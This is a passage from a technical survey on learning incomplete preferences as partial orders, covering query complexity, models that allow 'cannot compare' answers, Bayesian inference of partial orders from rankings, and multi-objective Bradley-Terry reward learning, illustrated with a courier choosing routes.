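The discouraging figure of half of all pairs reflects the shape of a typical large partial order. Almost all large partial orders have three levels, and the middle level contains half the items, none ranked against each other. These orders are therefore extremely wide, where width is the size of the largest group of mutually unranked items.

Narrower orders take far fewer comparisons to learn. By Dilworth's theorem, the items in an order of width w can be split into w completely ranked chains. To place a new item, the learner compares it with members of each chain. Members above the new item are at the top of the chain, those below it are at the bottom, and any that cannot be compared with it are in between. Two binary searches per chain find the boundaries between these groups, halving the remaining range with every question.

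This takes on the order of wn log n questions in total. Daskalakis and colleagues reduced the number to the order of n(w + log n) by asking fewer questions for insertions that rule out few of the remaining possible orders. No algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. With 1,000 items and a width of 5, the expression n(w + log₂ n) is about 15,000, compared with 499,500 pairs. Without a limit on the width, the learner may have to ask about every pair.

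Often the learner only needs the best items, those with nothing ranked above them. Fan, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *The Randomized Query Complexity of Finding Minimal Elements in Bounded-Width Posets*, proved that for a fixed width w, the best randomised method needs about (w + 1)n/2 questions on average in the hardest case. Their result is for finding the lowest items, but it also applies to finding the best ones, because reversing the order turns one problem into the other. In the example, that is about 3,000 questions, of which about 2,000 get the answer "neither".

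Preference orders may well be wide, though. Suppose nine routes score (1, 9), (2, 8) and so on up to (9, 1). Courier I doesn't rank any two of them against each other, so the width is nine and the learner has to query all 36 pairs. Two reward weights fully describe this order, but a learner that has no information about speed and safety can't use this.

### When "neither" only means "not yet asked"

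Many sorting algorithms also use partial orders, but only to record progress towards a complete one. *Tight Bounds for Sorting Under Partial Information* (van der Hoog and Rutschmann, 2024) starts with a known partial order and looks for a hidden complete order that agrees with it. If e complete orders agree with the known partial order, any algorithm needs at least log₂ e further comparisons in the worst case.

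If someone ranks all four routes, and we know only that A+ is above A and A is above A−, B could be in any of four places. We can find its place with two questions, by comparing B with A and then, depending on the answer, with A+ or A−. For courier I, the same diagram of known rankings is already the final answer. Daskalakis and colleagues draw this distinction, describing incomparability in their problem as "inherent, rather than representing temporary lack of information".

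A method that allows non-answers therefore doesn't necessarily model incomplete preferences. In *Comparison Based Learning from Weak Oracles* (2018), the respondent answers "?" when not confident, so the answer reflects the respondent's knowledge. In *Learning when to rank*, Morel-Balbi and Kirkley (2025) infer rankings that leave items tied unless there is enough evidence to separate them, so more matches between two tied sports teams could break the tie.

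### Noisy answers and the similarity model

Respondents make mistakes, and a mistake does more harm when the learner skips questions and infers their answers from earlier ones. For example, one wrong "neither" about B and A− would also affect what the learner infers about B and A. Probabilistic models deal with this by fitting all the answers together.

In the model of Xu and colleagues, every item i has a score sᵢ. The answer depends on the difference in scores, a random error ε and a margin λ:

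$$\text{answer}=\begin{cases}\text{first} & \text{if } s_i-s_j+\varepsilon>\lambda,\\ \text{second} & \text{if } s_i-s_j+\varepsilon<-\lambda,\\ \text{can't decide} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The learner estimates the scores and the margin together. This problem is convex, so the learner cannot get stuck at a poor local solution. The resulting order puts i above j whenever sᵢ − sⱼ is greater than λ.

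In a test on image quality, the Bradley-Terry version of the method ranked 93% of the pairs on which people had expressed a preference, and 91% of those rankings were correct. Among the rival methods, the one that ranked the most pairs put a threshold on estimated choice probabilities. It ranked 83% of the pairs with about the same accuracy.

But Xu and colleagues define items as incomparable when they are "too similar", which merges incomparability with indifference. Two identical routes have a score difference of zero, so the model classifies them as incomparable, although any courier would be indifferent between them. Routes A and B are very different, but the model can leave them unranked only by giving them nearly the same score.

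The model cannot represent courier I's order of A+, A, A− and B. If A+ is above A and A is above A−, the scores in each pair differ by more than λ, so the scores of A+ and A− differ by more than 2λ. If B is unranked against both A+ and A−, its score is within λ of each, so their scores differ by at most 2λ. No scores and margin can satisfy both conditions, so however much data the learner has, it must drop one of courier I's rankings or add one that courier I does not have.

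In another of the paper's experiments, volunteers compared 25 photographs and either chose the older person or answered that it was difficult to judge. The true ages form a complete order, so a volunteer who couldn't decide was unsure about a fact. The model treats this uncertainty the same way as a lack of preference.

### From an order of trajectories to a vector of utilities

Drago and colleagues start from a preorder of trajectories, the kind of result the query algorithms produce. They look for numbers that represent this preorder and don't address how to learn it from samples. A vector utility gives each trajectory m numbers, and it is compatible with the preorder if the m functions that give these numbers form a multi-utility representation of it. The practical problem is how small m can be.

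A linear extension of a partial order is a complete order that keeps all of its rankings. The order dimension is the smallest number of linear extensions whose shared rankings are exactly those of the partial order. Drago and colleagues proved that the order dimension is also the smallest number of components a compatible utility can have.

Two are enough for courier I's four routes. One linear extension is B, A+, A, A− from best to worst, and the other is A+, A, A−, B. Numbering the places from 4 down to 1 gives these utilities:

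| Route | First utility | Second utility |
|---|---|---|
| A+ | 3 | 4 |
| A | 2 | 3 |
| A− | 1 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 1 |

Finding the smallest number of components is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Even deciding whether three are enough is NP-hard. Drago and colleagues therefore propose a faster method that may use more components than necessary:

1. Split the trajectories into w chains, where w is the width.
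2. For each chain, build a linear extension that puts the chain's members above everything they are unranked against.
3. Number the places in each linear extension to get one utility per chain.

This works because two unranked trajectories are in different chains, so each ranks above the other in one of the linear extensions. The number of components equals the width, which can be much larger than the dimension. For the nine routes from (1, 9) to (9, 1), the method produces nine utilities, though two would be enough. Even in the paper's example, which has seven trajectories and a width of 3, the first two of the three linear extensions already define the order.

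The numbers in these utilities are largely arbitrary, since any others in the same order would also be compatible. This matters when comparing policies, which are lotteries over trajectories. Drago and colleagues say that one policy dominates another only if its expected utility is higher under every compatible utility. If the person ranks all the trajectories, one policy weakly dominates another exactly when, for every n, it is at least as likely to produce one of the n best trajectories.

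In one of their examples with four trajectories, these cumulative probabilities are 40%, 70% and 80% for one policy, and 30%, 50% and 90% for the other. Neither policy dominates, even though the person ranks every trajectory. A complete order of outcomes can therefore leave policies unranked, as with error-free comparisons of trajectories.

With a partial order, the test has to hold for every linear extension, and there may be an enormous number of them. The test can still be done in time polynomial in the number of trajectories, although Drago and colleagues found no efficient method and conjectured that the problem is hard. The test only concerns sets of trajectories that include everything ranked above any of their members. Finding the set on which a policy falls furthest behind is a maximum-closure problem, which standard network-flow algorithms can solve. The number of trajectories is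 the larger obstacle, since there can be about a million with only two states, two actions and ten steps.

Efficient planning requires rewards for single steps, not utilities for whole trajectories. Drago and colleagues choose the utilities and step rewards together so that they match as closely as possible. If the remaining total squared error is η, switching between the Pareto-optimal policies for the utilities and those for the step rewards lowers summed expected utility by at most 2√(mη).

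### Several priorities within one person

The methods so far learn which pairs are unranked but not why. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person as having several priorities, each of which ranks everything. Priority j has a weight ωⱼ, and the weights sum to 1. When the person compares two options, priority j favours the first by δⱼ, which is negative if it favours the second. The model adds up the evidence for each side separately:

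$$s^+=\sum_j \omega_j\max(\delta_j,0),\qquad s^-=\sum_j \omega_j\max(-\delta_j,0).$$

Two thresholds then determine the person's state. If the total evidence s⁺ + s⁻ is below τᵣ, the person is indifferent. If there is enough evidence but the two sides differ by less than a fraction τκ of the total, the person is in conflict. Otherwise the person prefers the side with more evidence.

For a courier who gives speed and safety equal weight, with scores divided by 10, τᵣ = 0.25 and τκ = 0.6, the model gives these results:

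| Comparison | Evidence for first | Evidence for second | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.300 | 0.300 | Conflict |
| A+ or B | 0.325 | 0.275 | Conflict |
| C or A | 0.250 | 0.050 | Prefers C |
| A+ or A | 0.050 | 0 | Indifferent |

Unlike the similarity model, this one separates a hard choice from an unimportant one. A small improvement to A doesn't remove its conflict with B. However, "indifferent" has a looser meaning here than usual. A+ is better than A on both scores, and the model counts the courier as indifferent between them only because the improvement is so small.

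Apart from the indifference threshold, the model's preferences are a unanimity order. The person prefers the first option when s⁻ is at most ρs⁺, where ρ = (1 − τκ)/(1 + τκ). This condition holds exactly when the first option wins for every choice of multipliers, where each priority's weight is multiplied by its own number between ρ and 1. With τκ = 0.6, ρ is 0.25, so the ratio between the weights on speed and safety can range from 1:4 to 4:1. The weight on speed then ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, which gives exactly courier I's order.

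### What forced answers cost and what indecision reports save

Flanigan and Si tested the model on simulated people. Each decision was a choice among five candidates described by five features. Each person gave every feature a weight, and the learner had to estimate these five weights. At every step, it drew 50 random questions and asked the one whose answer it expected to be most informative. The results are averages over 40 randomly drawn sets of weights.

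In the first experiment, people had to choose even when they were in conflict or indifferent, and both thresholds were 0.25. The learner assumed that all answers followed the Bradley-Terry model. Flanigan and Si tried three ways an undecided person might choose, and measured how much utility the learned rule lost as a share of the available range.

| How the undecided person chooses | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
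|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows the most important priority that is decisive on its own | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The errors in the weights were between 14% and 24% of the largest possible error. The learned rule was still nearly as good as the best one in typical decisions because many different weights pick the same candidate. The errors are more serious if the weights themselves matter, such as when someone wants to read them as a statement of the person's values. In 38 of 40 runs, people who followed their most important priority when undecided appeared to care about it more than they actually did.

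In the second experiment, people could report that they were undecided. With both thresholds at 0.4, the learner's total error in the weights fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions and was 0.014 after 100. When people were forced to answer, the error was still 0.16, even though they answered exactly as the learner assumed. Discarding the undecided answers gave an error of 0.34.

Indecision reports help because they are precise. If someone prefers the first option, the evidence for it could be slightly or overwhelmingly stronger, but a report of conflict means the two sides are nearly balanced. The learner did almost as well when it also had to estimate the thresholds. It did better with forced answers only at the highest thresholds, where people were undecided about most questions.

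A single "undecided" answer worked about as well as separate answers for conflict and indifference. Given the weights and thresholds, the learner can compute whether a pair should produce conflict or indifference.

The simulated people all have exact weights, so the experiment shows that indecision reports help find such weights if they exist, but it doesn't show that real people have them. A learner that keeps the weights but discards the thresholds will rank almost every pair, including those the person felt conflicted about. Flanigan and Si avoid claiming that the rule with the highest weighted total is the one the person most prefers.

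### Priorities that leave no trace in local comparisons

Sometimes a person has preferences about a decision rule as a whole, and questions about single cases cannot reveal them. Suppose a rule allocates two equally valuable goods between two people, a and b, and an egalitarian wants each of them to get one. The egalitarian would give the first good to a if the second goes to b, and to b if the second goes to a. A question about the first good alone does not specify who gets the second, so the egalitarian priority supports both answers equally.

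Flanigan and Si proved that when a priority is balanced like this on every question, forced comparisons of single cases contain no information about its weight. The answers are the same as those of someone without that priority, except possibly for how noisy they are. No algorithm can recover the weight from them, even with unlimited data and even if it is designed to allow for the priority.

Suppose the person is almost entirely egalitarian but gives a small weight to helping family, and *a* is a relative. The learner detects only the concern for family and gives both goods to *a*. As the weight on family shrinks towards zero, this rule becomes almost as bad, by the person's own standards, as the worst possible rule.

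Allowing the answer "cannot compare" would help only sometimes. If the person averages over what might happen to the second good, the egalitarian evidence cancels out and the learner cannot detect it. If the person considers the best case for each side, the evidence on both sides increases and may appear as conflict. Asking the person to compare whole rules, or to describe their priorities in words, is more direct. Flanigan and Si recommend asking for the priorities first and then using comparisons to estimate their weights.

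### Fatigue, ambiguity and ignorance

All of these methods assume that "cannot compare" means the options are incomparable, but people may choose it because they are tired, find the question unclear or don't know enough about the options. In the data of Xu and colleagues, for example, voters on a website compared universities by how much they would like to attend them, and 1,603 of the 11,012 answers were "I can't decide". Some of these voters had never heard of one or both universities. Xu and colleagues blame such answers for performance about 10% lower than on their other datasets, a drop they consider reasonable.

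Flanigan and Si acknowledge that people may overuse the "cannot compare" option to avoid the effort of deciding, and that their simulations leave this out. Their evidence that real indecision is common comes from an earlier set of 20 interviews about who should receive a donated kidney. They looked for signs such as going back and forth, hedging or discomfort with choosing, and 18 of the 20 participants showed at least one. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." That doesn't sound like avoiding effort, though some of the other signs, such as hedging, could also come from an unclear question.

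Offering a "cannot compare" option can change how respondents answer. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested language models on partial orders for which the correct answers were known. When the models answered freely, Claude often ranked pairs that the order left unranked. A multiple-choice format mostly corrected this, but it also made Claude less likely to give definite answers on pairs that the order did rank. People may not behave the same way, but a study that offers "cannot compare" should include some pairs with a clear answer, to measure how often respondents choose "cannot compare" for those pairs.

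Transitivity can also be used to check answers. If someone ranks A+ above A and A above A−, but answers "neither" for A+ and A−, at least one answer is wrong. A learner can look for such contradictions by asking some of the questions whose answers it has already inferred. Random lapses from fatigue will tend to produce them.

A voter who has never heard of one university may answer "neither" whenever it comes up and rank all the others consistently. These answers form a valid partial order, so repeating the comparisons would not reveal the voter's ignorance. The website did let voters give a reason, such as "I don't know enough about either idea" or "I think both ideas are the same", but the model of Xu and colleagues treats all these answers as the same.

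## Inferring a partial order from complete rankings

Many datasets contain only complete rankings, so people had no chance to answer "cannot compare". A learner can still infer that a pair is unranked if it has several rankings of the same options. If A+ always comes before A but B appears anywhere in the list, one explanation is that the person ranks A+ above A but doesn't rank B against either.

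Jiang and Nicholls (2024), in *Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference for Partial Orders with Ties from Rank Data*, apply this idea to witness lists from early twelfth-century English royal charters, which name witnesses roughly in order of status. They stress that for some pairs "the physical reality may be that no order exists", so a missing relation need not reflect missing knowledge. In their example, a university's academic administrator and its deputy head of department are unranked because neither manages the other.

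### From rankings back to the order

For the routes A+, A and B, courier I's order has three linear extensions, or complete orders that keep all of its rankings:

1. A+, A, B
2. A+, B, A
3. B, A+, A

The other three ways to rank the routes put A above A+, so courier I would never give them. To recover the order, the learner takes the intersection of the rankings courier I does give, keeping only the comparisons common to all of them. A+ is above A in all three, while B is above each of the other routes in some rankings and below it in others, so the intersection is exactly courier I's order. The first and third rankings would be enough, but the first and second would not, because both put A+ above B and their intersection would wrongly include that comparison.

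The simplest statistical model makes every linear extension equally likely. If L(h) is the set of linear extensions of an order h, each has probability 1/|L(h)|, and any other ranking has probability zero. Suppose the learner sees each of the three rankings once. Courier I's order gives these data a probability of (1/3)³ = 1/27. An order that ranks nothing allows all six rankings and gives (1/6)³ = 1/216, and every complete order gives zero. In general, the intersection of the observed rankings gives the data the highest probability under this model, because it has the fewest extensions of any order that allows all the data. In this example, it matches Courier I's order 74% of the time after five rankings drawn at random from the three, and 97% of the time after ten.

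The same data could instead be fitted with a model that gives each route a single score, such as the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to whole rankings. A+ comes before B in two thirds of the extensions, and B comes before A in two thirds. The Plackett-Luce model can match both frequencies, but it then predicts that A will come before A+ in 20% of rankings. Under that prediction, the chance of this never happening in 20 rankings is about 1%. So the evidence against a single set of scores is that some pairs often reverse while another never does.

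### A posterior over partial orders

A Bayesian learner needs a prior over partial orders. Giving them all equal probability has the odd effect that adding an irrelevant item can change the probability that two others are unranked. Two items have three possible partial orders, one of which leaves them unranked, so that probability is 1/3. With a third item there are 19 possible partial orders, 7 of which leave the original pair unranked, so the probability rises to about 37%.

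Jiang and Nicholls use a different prior, in which each item gets K random numbers and ranks above another item only if all K of its numbers are higher. This is equivalent to drawing a random multi-utility representation with K utilities. If the numbers are independent, any given pair is ranked with probability 2^(1−K), because the other K − 1 comparisons have to agree with the first. Adding a third item no longer changes the probabilities for the original pair. Correlation between an item's numbers makes agreement more likely and produces longer chains. Jiang and Nicholls treat both K and the correlation as unknown.

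The likelihood has to allow for mistakes, since a single wrong ranking would otherwise delete a correct relation for good. Jiang and Nicholls assume that someone draws a linear extension ℓ and then records a possibly garbled version y. Under Mallows noise, the probability of y falls exponentially with d(ℓ, y), the number of pairs on which the two rankings disagree:

$$P(y\mid h,\theta)=\frac{1}{|L(h)|}\sum_{\ell\in L(h)}\frac{e^{-\theta\, d(\ell,y)}}{\Psi(\theta)}.$$

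Here Ψ(θ) makes the probabilities sum to 1, and a larger θ means less noise. At θ = 2.7, a value from the paper's simulations, courier I's order gives the forbidden ranking A, A+, B a probability of about 2%. If this ranking appears once, four rankings that respect the order are enough for it to fit the data better than an order that ranks nothing.

The program then runs Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling, proposing changes to the items' numbers and accepting or rejecting them as in Bayesian IRL. It derives a partial order from each sample. The shares of samples that rank A above B, rank B above A, or leave them unordered give the posterior probabilities of those three possibilities.

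A posterior over partial orders, unlike one over single rewards, includes hypotheses that leave pairs unranked, so the learner can be uncertain whether a pair is incomparable. Suppose A comes before B in four of five rankings, and the prior gives a probability of 1/3 each to A ranking above B, B ranking above A, and the two being incomparable. The posterior then depends on how often the learner expects rankings to reverse a pair by mistake.

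| Error rate | A above B | B above A | Unranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 24% | 0% | 76% |
| 5% | 57% | 0% | 43% |
| 20% | 72% | 1% | 27% |

If A is instead above B in 50 of 100 rankings, this learner becomes confident that the two are unranked, whereas a learner with a posterior over single rewards becomes confident that they are tied.

However, "unranked" in this model may still mean indifferent. Jiang and Nicholls define two items as tied if they have the same relations to every other item. Replacing such a tie with an unranked pair leaves the linear extensions unchanged, so rankings cannot distinguish the two cases, however many there are, and their relative probability stays the same as in the prior. The model includes ties mainly to favour hierarchies made up of groups of equals.

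The distinction becomes visible if the rankings include A+, a slightly improved version of A, which in effect builds the small-improvement test into the data. If A and B were tied, A+ would rank above both except by mistake, so a ranking that puts B ahead of A+ is evidence against a tie.

A single reversal can be hard to interpret. Two charter lists from 1131–1133 name the same four bishops in the same order, except that Henry of Winchester and Gilbert of London swap places. Jiang and Nicholls offer three explanations. The two men may have been incomparable, since Winchester was a separate seat of power, they may have been equals at the top, or Henry may have arrived late. Late arrival is less likely because historians expect few errors in documents that dealt with valuable property, but this doesn't help distinguish the other two explanations.

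### A smooth version of the model

Counting linear extensions is slow, because ten unordered items already have more than 3.6 million, and a sampler has to repeat the count for each partial order it tries. A faster model builds each ranking one item at a time, always choosing from the items with no remaining item above them. But the sampler still has to jump between discrete partial orders. A small change to the numbers that represent an item usually leaves the partial order unchanged, so the likelihood has no useful gradient for the sampler to follow.

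Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Differentiable Bayesian Relaxation for Latent Partial-Order Inference*, smooth out the jumps. Write u for an item's numbers. Item z ranks above item x when the smallest of the gaps u_{zk} − u_{xk} is positive. The paper replaces this smallest gap with a smooth approximation M, and the yes-or-no answer with a score D between 0 and 1:

$$M(z,x)=-\tau\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{-(u_{zk}-u_{xk})/\tau},\qquad D(z,x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma M(z,x)}}.$$

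As τ shrinks and γ grows, D approaches the exact answer. Suppose each route's numbers are its speed and safety scores, with τ = 0.1 and γ = 10. A+ beats A by 0.5 on both scores, so M is 0.43 and D is about 0.99. A and B each beat the other by 6 on one score, so D is almost zero in both directions and the pair is unranked. D is also approximately transitive, because M(z, x) is never less than M(z, y) + M(y, x).

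Since D changes smoothly, the learner can use samplers that follow the slope of the posterior, or fit a simpler distribution to the posterior. Li, Sun and colleagues tested both methods on 68 witness lists from 1134–1138, which name 45 people. The table uses WAIC, an estimate of how badly a model would predict new lists, so lower is better.

| Method | WAIC | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth model, sampled | 956.5 | 27 |
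| Smooth model, Gaussian approximation | 999.4 | 5.5 |
| Exact order model, sampled | 1010.4 | 70 |
| Best Plackett-Luce model | 1588.6 | – |

The recovered orders broadly match the witnesses' titles, which were not given to the models. In simulations, one version of the method handled 100 items. In its best run, it found 94% of the true rankings, and 98% of the rankings it returned were correct.

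They also inferred which steps must come before others in cloud-computing tasks, using records of the order in which AI agents carried out the steps. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of inferred rankings that are correct with the share of true rankings found. The sampled smooth model scored 0.98, and the exact one scored 0.99 but took five times as long. A generic method for learning directed graphs scored 0.56 with the same rule for choosing the next step. This suggests that much of the accuracy comes from representing the order with several numbers per item, which guarantees transitivity.

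### Related orders for different people

A single partial order fitted to rankings from several people will treat items they disagree about as unordered, even if each person has a clear preference between them. In *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking*, Li, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) give each person a separate partial order and pull these orders towards a shared one. The numbers that define each person's order are a mixture of the shared order's numbers and random variation. A coupling parameter sets how similar the orders are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). A second version sorts people into clusters and learns one order per cluster.

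In simulations with three hidden groups and weak coupling, the clustered model had average F1 scores between 0.85 and 0.98, while a model with a single order for everyone had scores between 0.43 and 0.74. In another simulation, lengthening each ranking from two of the ten items to all ten raised the average F1 from 0.46 to 0.81. Quadrupling the number of rankings per person had a smaller effect, raising the average from 0.53 to 0.69.

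The paper also uses two sets of real judgments. In the first, 46 listeners each made 30 forced choices between pairs drawn from 12 synthetic sounds, and about 80% of them made choices that contained cycles. The clustered model had a WAIC of 1,594, compared with 2,047 for a mixture of Plackett-Luce models and 3,182 for a mixture of Mallows models built around complete rankings. It found five clusters, several of which had a large top group of sounds that were not ranked against each other, and a few sounds that were clearly worse.

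These top layers may not represent incomparability. The paper also calls them "near-indifference sets", and the model does not allow ties, so it cannot distinguish indifference from incomparability. The simulations also recovered orders least reliably from data like these two-item lists.

In the second dataset, 111 people in Ghana ranked sweet potatoes three at a time, from 13 varieties. The clustered model again predicted better than a single partial order, with a WAIC of 314 against 388, and it also outperformed the mixtures of complete rankings. Li, Nicholls and colleagues call its better fit surprising because the orders it inferred were almost complete. A partial-order model can evidently predict better even when it finds few unranked pairs, so a better score alone is weak evidence that people have incomplete preferences.

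### Free pairs that never reverse

The learner can recognise a free pair only if the rankings show it in both orders. Both 2026 papers measure this with incomparable-pair coverage, the share of truly unranked pairs that appear in both orders somewhere in the data. If the two orders are equally likely, k independent rankings all agree by chance with probability

$$2\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^k = 2^{1-k},$$

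which is 6.25% for k = 5. With 20 unranked pairs, five rankings will miss a reversal for 1.25 pairs on average, and ten rankings for 0.04.

In longer lists, the two possible orders of an unranked pair can have very unequal probabilities. In an example from Li, Nicholls and colleagues, one item is unranked against all the others, which form a single chain. With ten items and every extension equally likely, the unranked item comes before the top of the chain in only one ranking out of ten, so five rankings all put that pair in the same order 59% of the time. If the person ranks just those two items, each order has a probability of one half. Long lists carry more information overall, but a few short ones may be better for checking a particular pair.

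When Li, Sun and colleagues raised coverage from 70% to 100% on simulated orders of 30 items, every method recovered the orders much better, and the samplers did so almost perfectly. At low coverage, the slow exact sampler did no better than the fast ones, so the missing reversals limited recovery and more computation would not have helped.

In real data, coverage can be much lower. Li, Nicholls and colleagues collected 60 successful runs of six tasks on Alibaba's cloud platform, 54 by language-model agents and 6 by experts. Coverage was 0% for the simplest task and between 20% and 56% for the others. The simplest task includes creating a network switch and a security group, which can happen in either order, but all 11 runs used the same order. If both orders had been equally likely, this would happen about one time in a thousand. The agents evidently tended to use one order, and the equal-probability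 model would wrongly infer that this order is required.

The paper nevertheless reports near-perfect recovery from these runs. This is surprising for the simplest task, whose runs contain no direct evidence that any pair is free. That information would have to come from the prior or from the other tasks, which share some steps with it. After the researchers added artificial runs to bring coverage to 100%, the model recovered five of the six task orders exactly and made one small error in the sixth.

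Calculating coverage also requires knowing the true order. Engineers can say which cloud operations depend on which, but nobody has a correct ordering of a person's values to compare the result against.

### Where reversals come from

Everything above assumes that a reversal means the order leaves the two options unranked. The most familiar alternative explanation is noise. Pairs such as A+ and A, where one option is better in every respect, give an estimate of the error rate, but people probably make more mistakes on close calls. A courier who slightly prefers A to B may reverse them often but never reverse A+ and A, and that pattern looks much like incomparability. One of the noise models of Li, Nicholls and colleagues makes errors more likely between items with similar average scores, but fitting it still involves deciding how much of the variation to treat as error.

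Changed circumstances can produce the same data without any mistakes. Suppose route B is excellent in dry weather, poor in rain and middling under cloud, and the courier has a complete ranking every day. If the three kinds of weather are equally common, B comes first, last and in the middle equally often, and the rankings have exactly the distribution that courier I's partial order predicts. A learner can discover the pattern only if it records the weather as well as the rankings. *Bayesian inference for partial orders from random linear extensions* (2022) accounts for one such change in the royal charters by letting the hierarchy vary over time.

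Several people with different complete rankings can also produce these data. Jiang and Nicholls point out that a partial-order model is equivalent to a mixture with one component for every complete order that respects the partial order. If the rankings aren't labeled by person, the learner can't distinguish courier I from three couriers who each hold one of the three complete rankings listed earlier and are consulted equally often. Labels help only if each person ranks the same options more than once.

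These problems matter less in the applications that motivated the models. There, the partial order describes a social hierarchy among many people, or which steps of a task need the results of other steps, rather than what one person values. To support a claim about one person's values, that person would have to rank the same options many times under the same recorded conditions, with enough time between rankings that they don't repeat their last answer from memory. The options should include slight improvements like A+, to estimate the error rate and to separate incomparability from indifference.

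Even then, the learner needs a reason to expect unranked options to appear in both orders. Jiang and Nicholls give one for queues. If neighbours keep swapping places at random whenever the hierarchy allows it, every linear extension becomes equally likely in the long run. It is much less clear that a person ranking values does anything similar. If courier I always lists the faster route first when unable to decide, A comes before B every time. After ten such rankings, a learner that starts with equal probabilities and assumes no errors puts the chance that the pair is unranked at about 0.1%.

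## Learning several rewards at once

A partial order records which routes courier I ranks, but a program that plans new routes needs rewards it can add up step by step. Multi-objective IRL therefore infers several reward functions, one for each thing the person cares about, such as speed and safety. The learner sees only the person's answers, so it has to infer both the objectives and how well each option does on them.

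Drago, Bianconi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, learn several rewards at once from a sample of noisy comparisons whose answers can include "cannot compare". Drago, Mussi and Metelli, by contrast, derived their vector utilities from a preorder that the learner already knew.

### Four answers and four scores

The person compares two trajectories and gives one of four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Each trajectory has a hidden vector u of d utilities, one per objective. The probability of each answer depends only on the difference δ between the two vectors. Drago and colleagues require that the most likely answer is

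- "first" if the first trajectory is far better on every objective,
- "second" if it is far worse on every objective,
- "indifferent" if all the differences are close to zero, and
- "incomparable" if the differences are large and equal in size, but some favour one trajectory and some the other.

These conditions cover only the extremes, so they leave room for mistakes and for many different models. The paper's own model, the multi-objective Bradley-Terry model, gives each answer a score h and makes its probability proportional to e^h. With δ̄ as the average of the d differences, the scores are

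$$h_{\text{first}}=\tfrac12\sum_i\delta_i,\qquad h_{\text{second}}=-\tfrac12\sum_i\delta_i,$$

$$h_{\text{indifferent}}=\alpha,\qquad h_{\text{incomparable}}=\gamma\sqrt{\sum_i(\delta_i-\bar\delta)^2}+\beta.$$

The square root measures how unevenly the differences are spread across the objectives, and it is zero when every objective favours the same trajectory by the same amount. γ is the person's sensitivity to this conflict. A higher α makes "indifferent" more common, and a higher β makes "incomparable" more common whether or not the objectives conflict. With one objective and no "incomparable" answer, the model reduces to Davidson's 1970 version of Bradley-Terry, which allows ties. Removing "indifferent" as well gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

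Suppose the courier's two objectives are speed and safety, with γ = 0.5, α = 1 and β = 0. Route A = (8, 2) differs from route B = (2, 8) by (6, −6). These differences sum to zero, so "A is better" and "B is better" both score 0, while "indifferent" scores 1. The square root of 6² + (−6)² is 8.49, and multiplying it by γ gives "incomparable" a score of 4.24. The exponentials of the four scores are 1, 1, 2.7 and 69.6, so the probability of "incomparable" is about 94%. The table adds three more comparisons, including one with C = (7, 7).

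| Comparison | First | Second | Indifferent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1% | 1% | 4% | 94% |
| A+ or B | 2% | 1% | 4% | 93% |
| A+ or A | 28% | 10% | 46% | 17% |
| C or A | 40% | 1% | 15% | 45% |

Improving A to A+ barely changes the answer against B, as the small-improvement test requires of incomparable options.

In the third row, the most common answer is "indifferent" even though A+ is better than A on both objectives. Any model that meets the third requirement gives this result when the improvement is small enough. With these parameters, "A+ is better" becomes the most likely answer only if A+ beats A by more than one point on each objective. The courier still prefers A+ about 2.7 times as often as A, so the direction is visible in the data.

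Drago and colleagues model "incomparable" answers that come from conflict between objectives, but not those that come from unclear questions or ignorance. The parameter β can account for a general reluctance to answer. But if the courier doesn't know one particular street, the model will probably infer a conflict between objectives from "incomparable" answers about routes that use it.

The square root also measures disagreement in size rather than in direction, which limits the number of objectives. It seems reasonable to require that "first" is more likely than "incomparable" whenever the first option is better on one objective and no worse on any other. With four objectives, no value of γ can satisfy this and the earlier requirements together:

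- If one option is a point better on three objectives and a point worse on the fourth, "first" scores 1 and the square root is 1.73. For "incomparable" to win when these differences are multiplied by a large number, γ must be above 0.58.
- If one option is a point better on one objective and equal on the rest, "first" scores 0.5 and the square root is 0.87. For "first" to stay ahead of "incomparable" at every scale, γ must be below 0.58.

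With two objectives, any γ between 0 and 0.71 works, and with three, any γ between 0.31 and 0.61 works. With four, both limits equal exactly 1/√3. With more than four, the lower limit is above the upper limit.

### Why the loss cannot be convex

The learner fits the model by finding the utilities and parameters that make the observed answers most probable. It does this by minimising a loss, the sum of −log(probability) over all the answers. For the ordinary Bradley-Terry model with linear utilities, this loss is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Drago and colleagues proved that with two or more objectives, no model that meets the four requirements has a loss that is convex in δ for every answer.

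The problem arises along lines where the objectives disagree, such as when two routes differ by (x, −x). As x goes from a large negative number to a large positive one, the most likely answer must change from "incomparable" to "indifferent" and back to "incomparable".

Bianconi, in *Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback*, a master's thesis that led to the paper, gives a short proof under stronger requirements. There, the probability of "incomparable" approaches 1 at both ends and 0 in the middle. The loss for that answer therefore starts near zero, rises without limit and returns to zero, and a convex function can't have a hump. The paper's weaker requirements allow much flatter curves, so its proof has to involve the other answers:

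1. At both ends, "incomparable" is the most likely of four answers, so its probability stays above 1/4 and its loss approaches a finite value. A convex function that levels off in both directions must be constant. "Incomparable" therefore has the same probability p all along the line, with p above 1/4.
2. In the middle, "indifferent" is more likely than "incomparable", so its probability is above p. The two can't add up to more than 1, so p is below 1/2.
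3. At the ends, "indifferent" is less likely than "incomparable", so its probability is lower there than in the middle. A convex loss that has started to rise has to keep rising without limit, so the probability of "indifferent" must fall to zero at both ends.
4. "First" and "second" then share the remaining 1 − p at each end. Neither can reach p, so each has a probability above 1 − 2p, which is positive. Their losses level off in both directions too, so these probabilities are also constant.
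5. If three of the four probabilities are constant, so is the fourth. "Indifferent" falls to zero at the ends, so it must be zero everywhere, which contradicts step 2.

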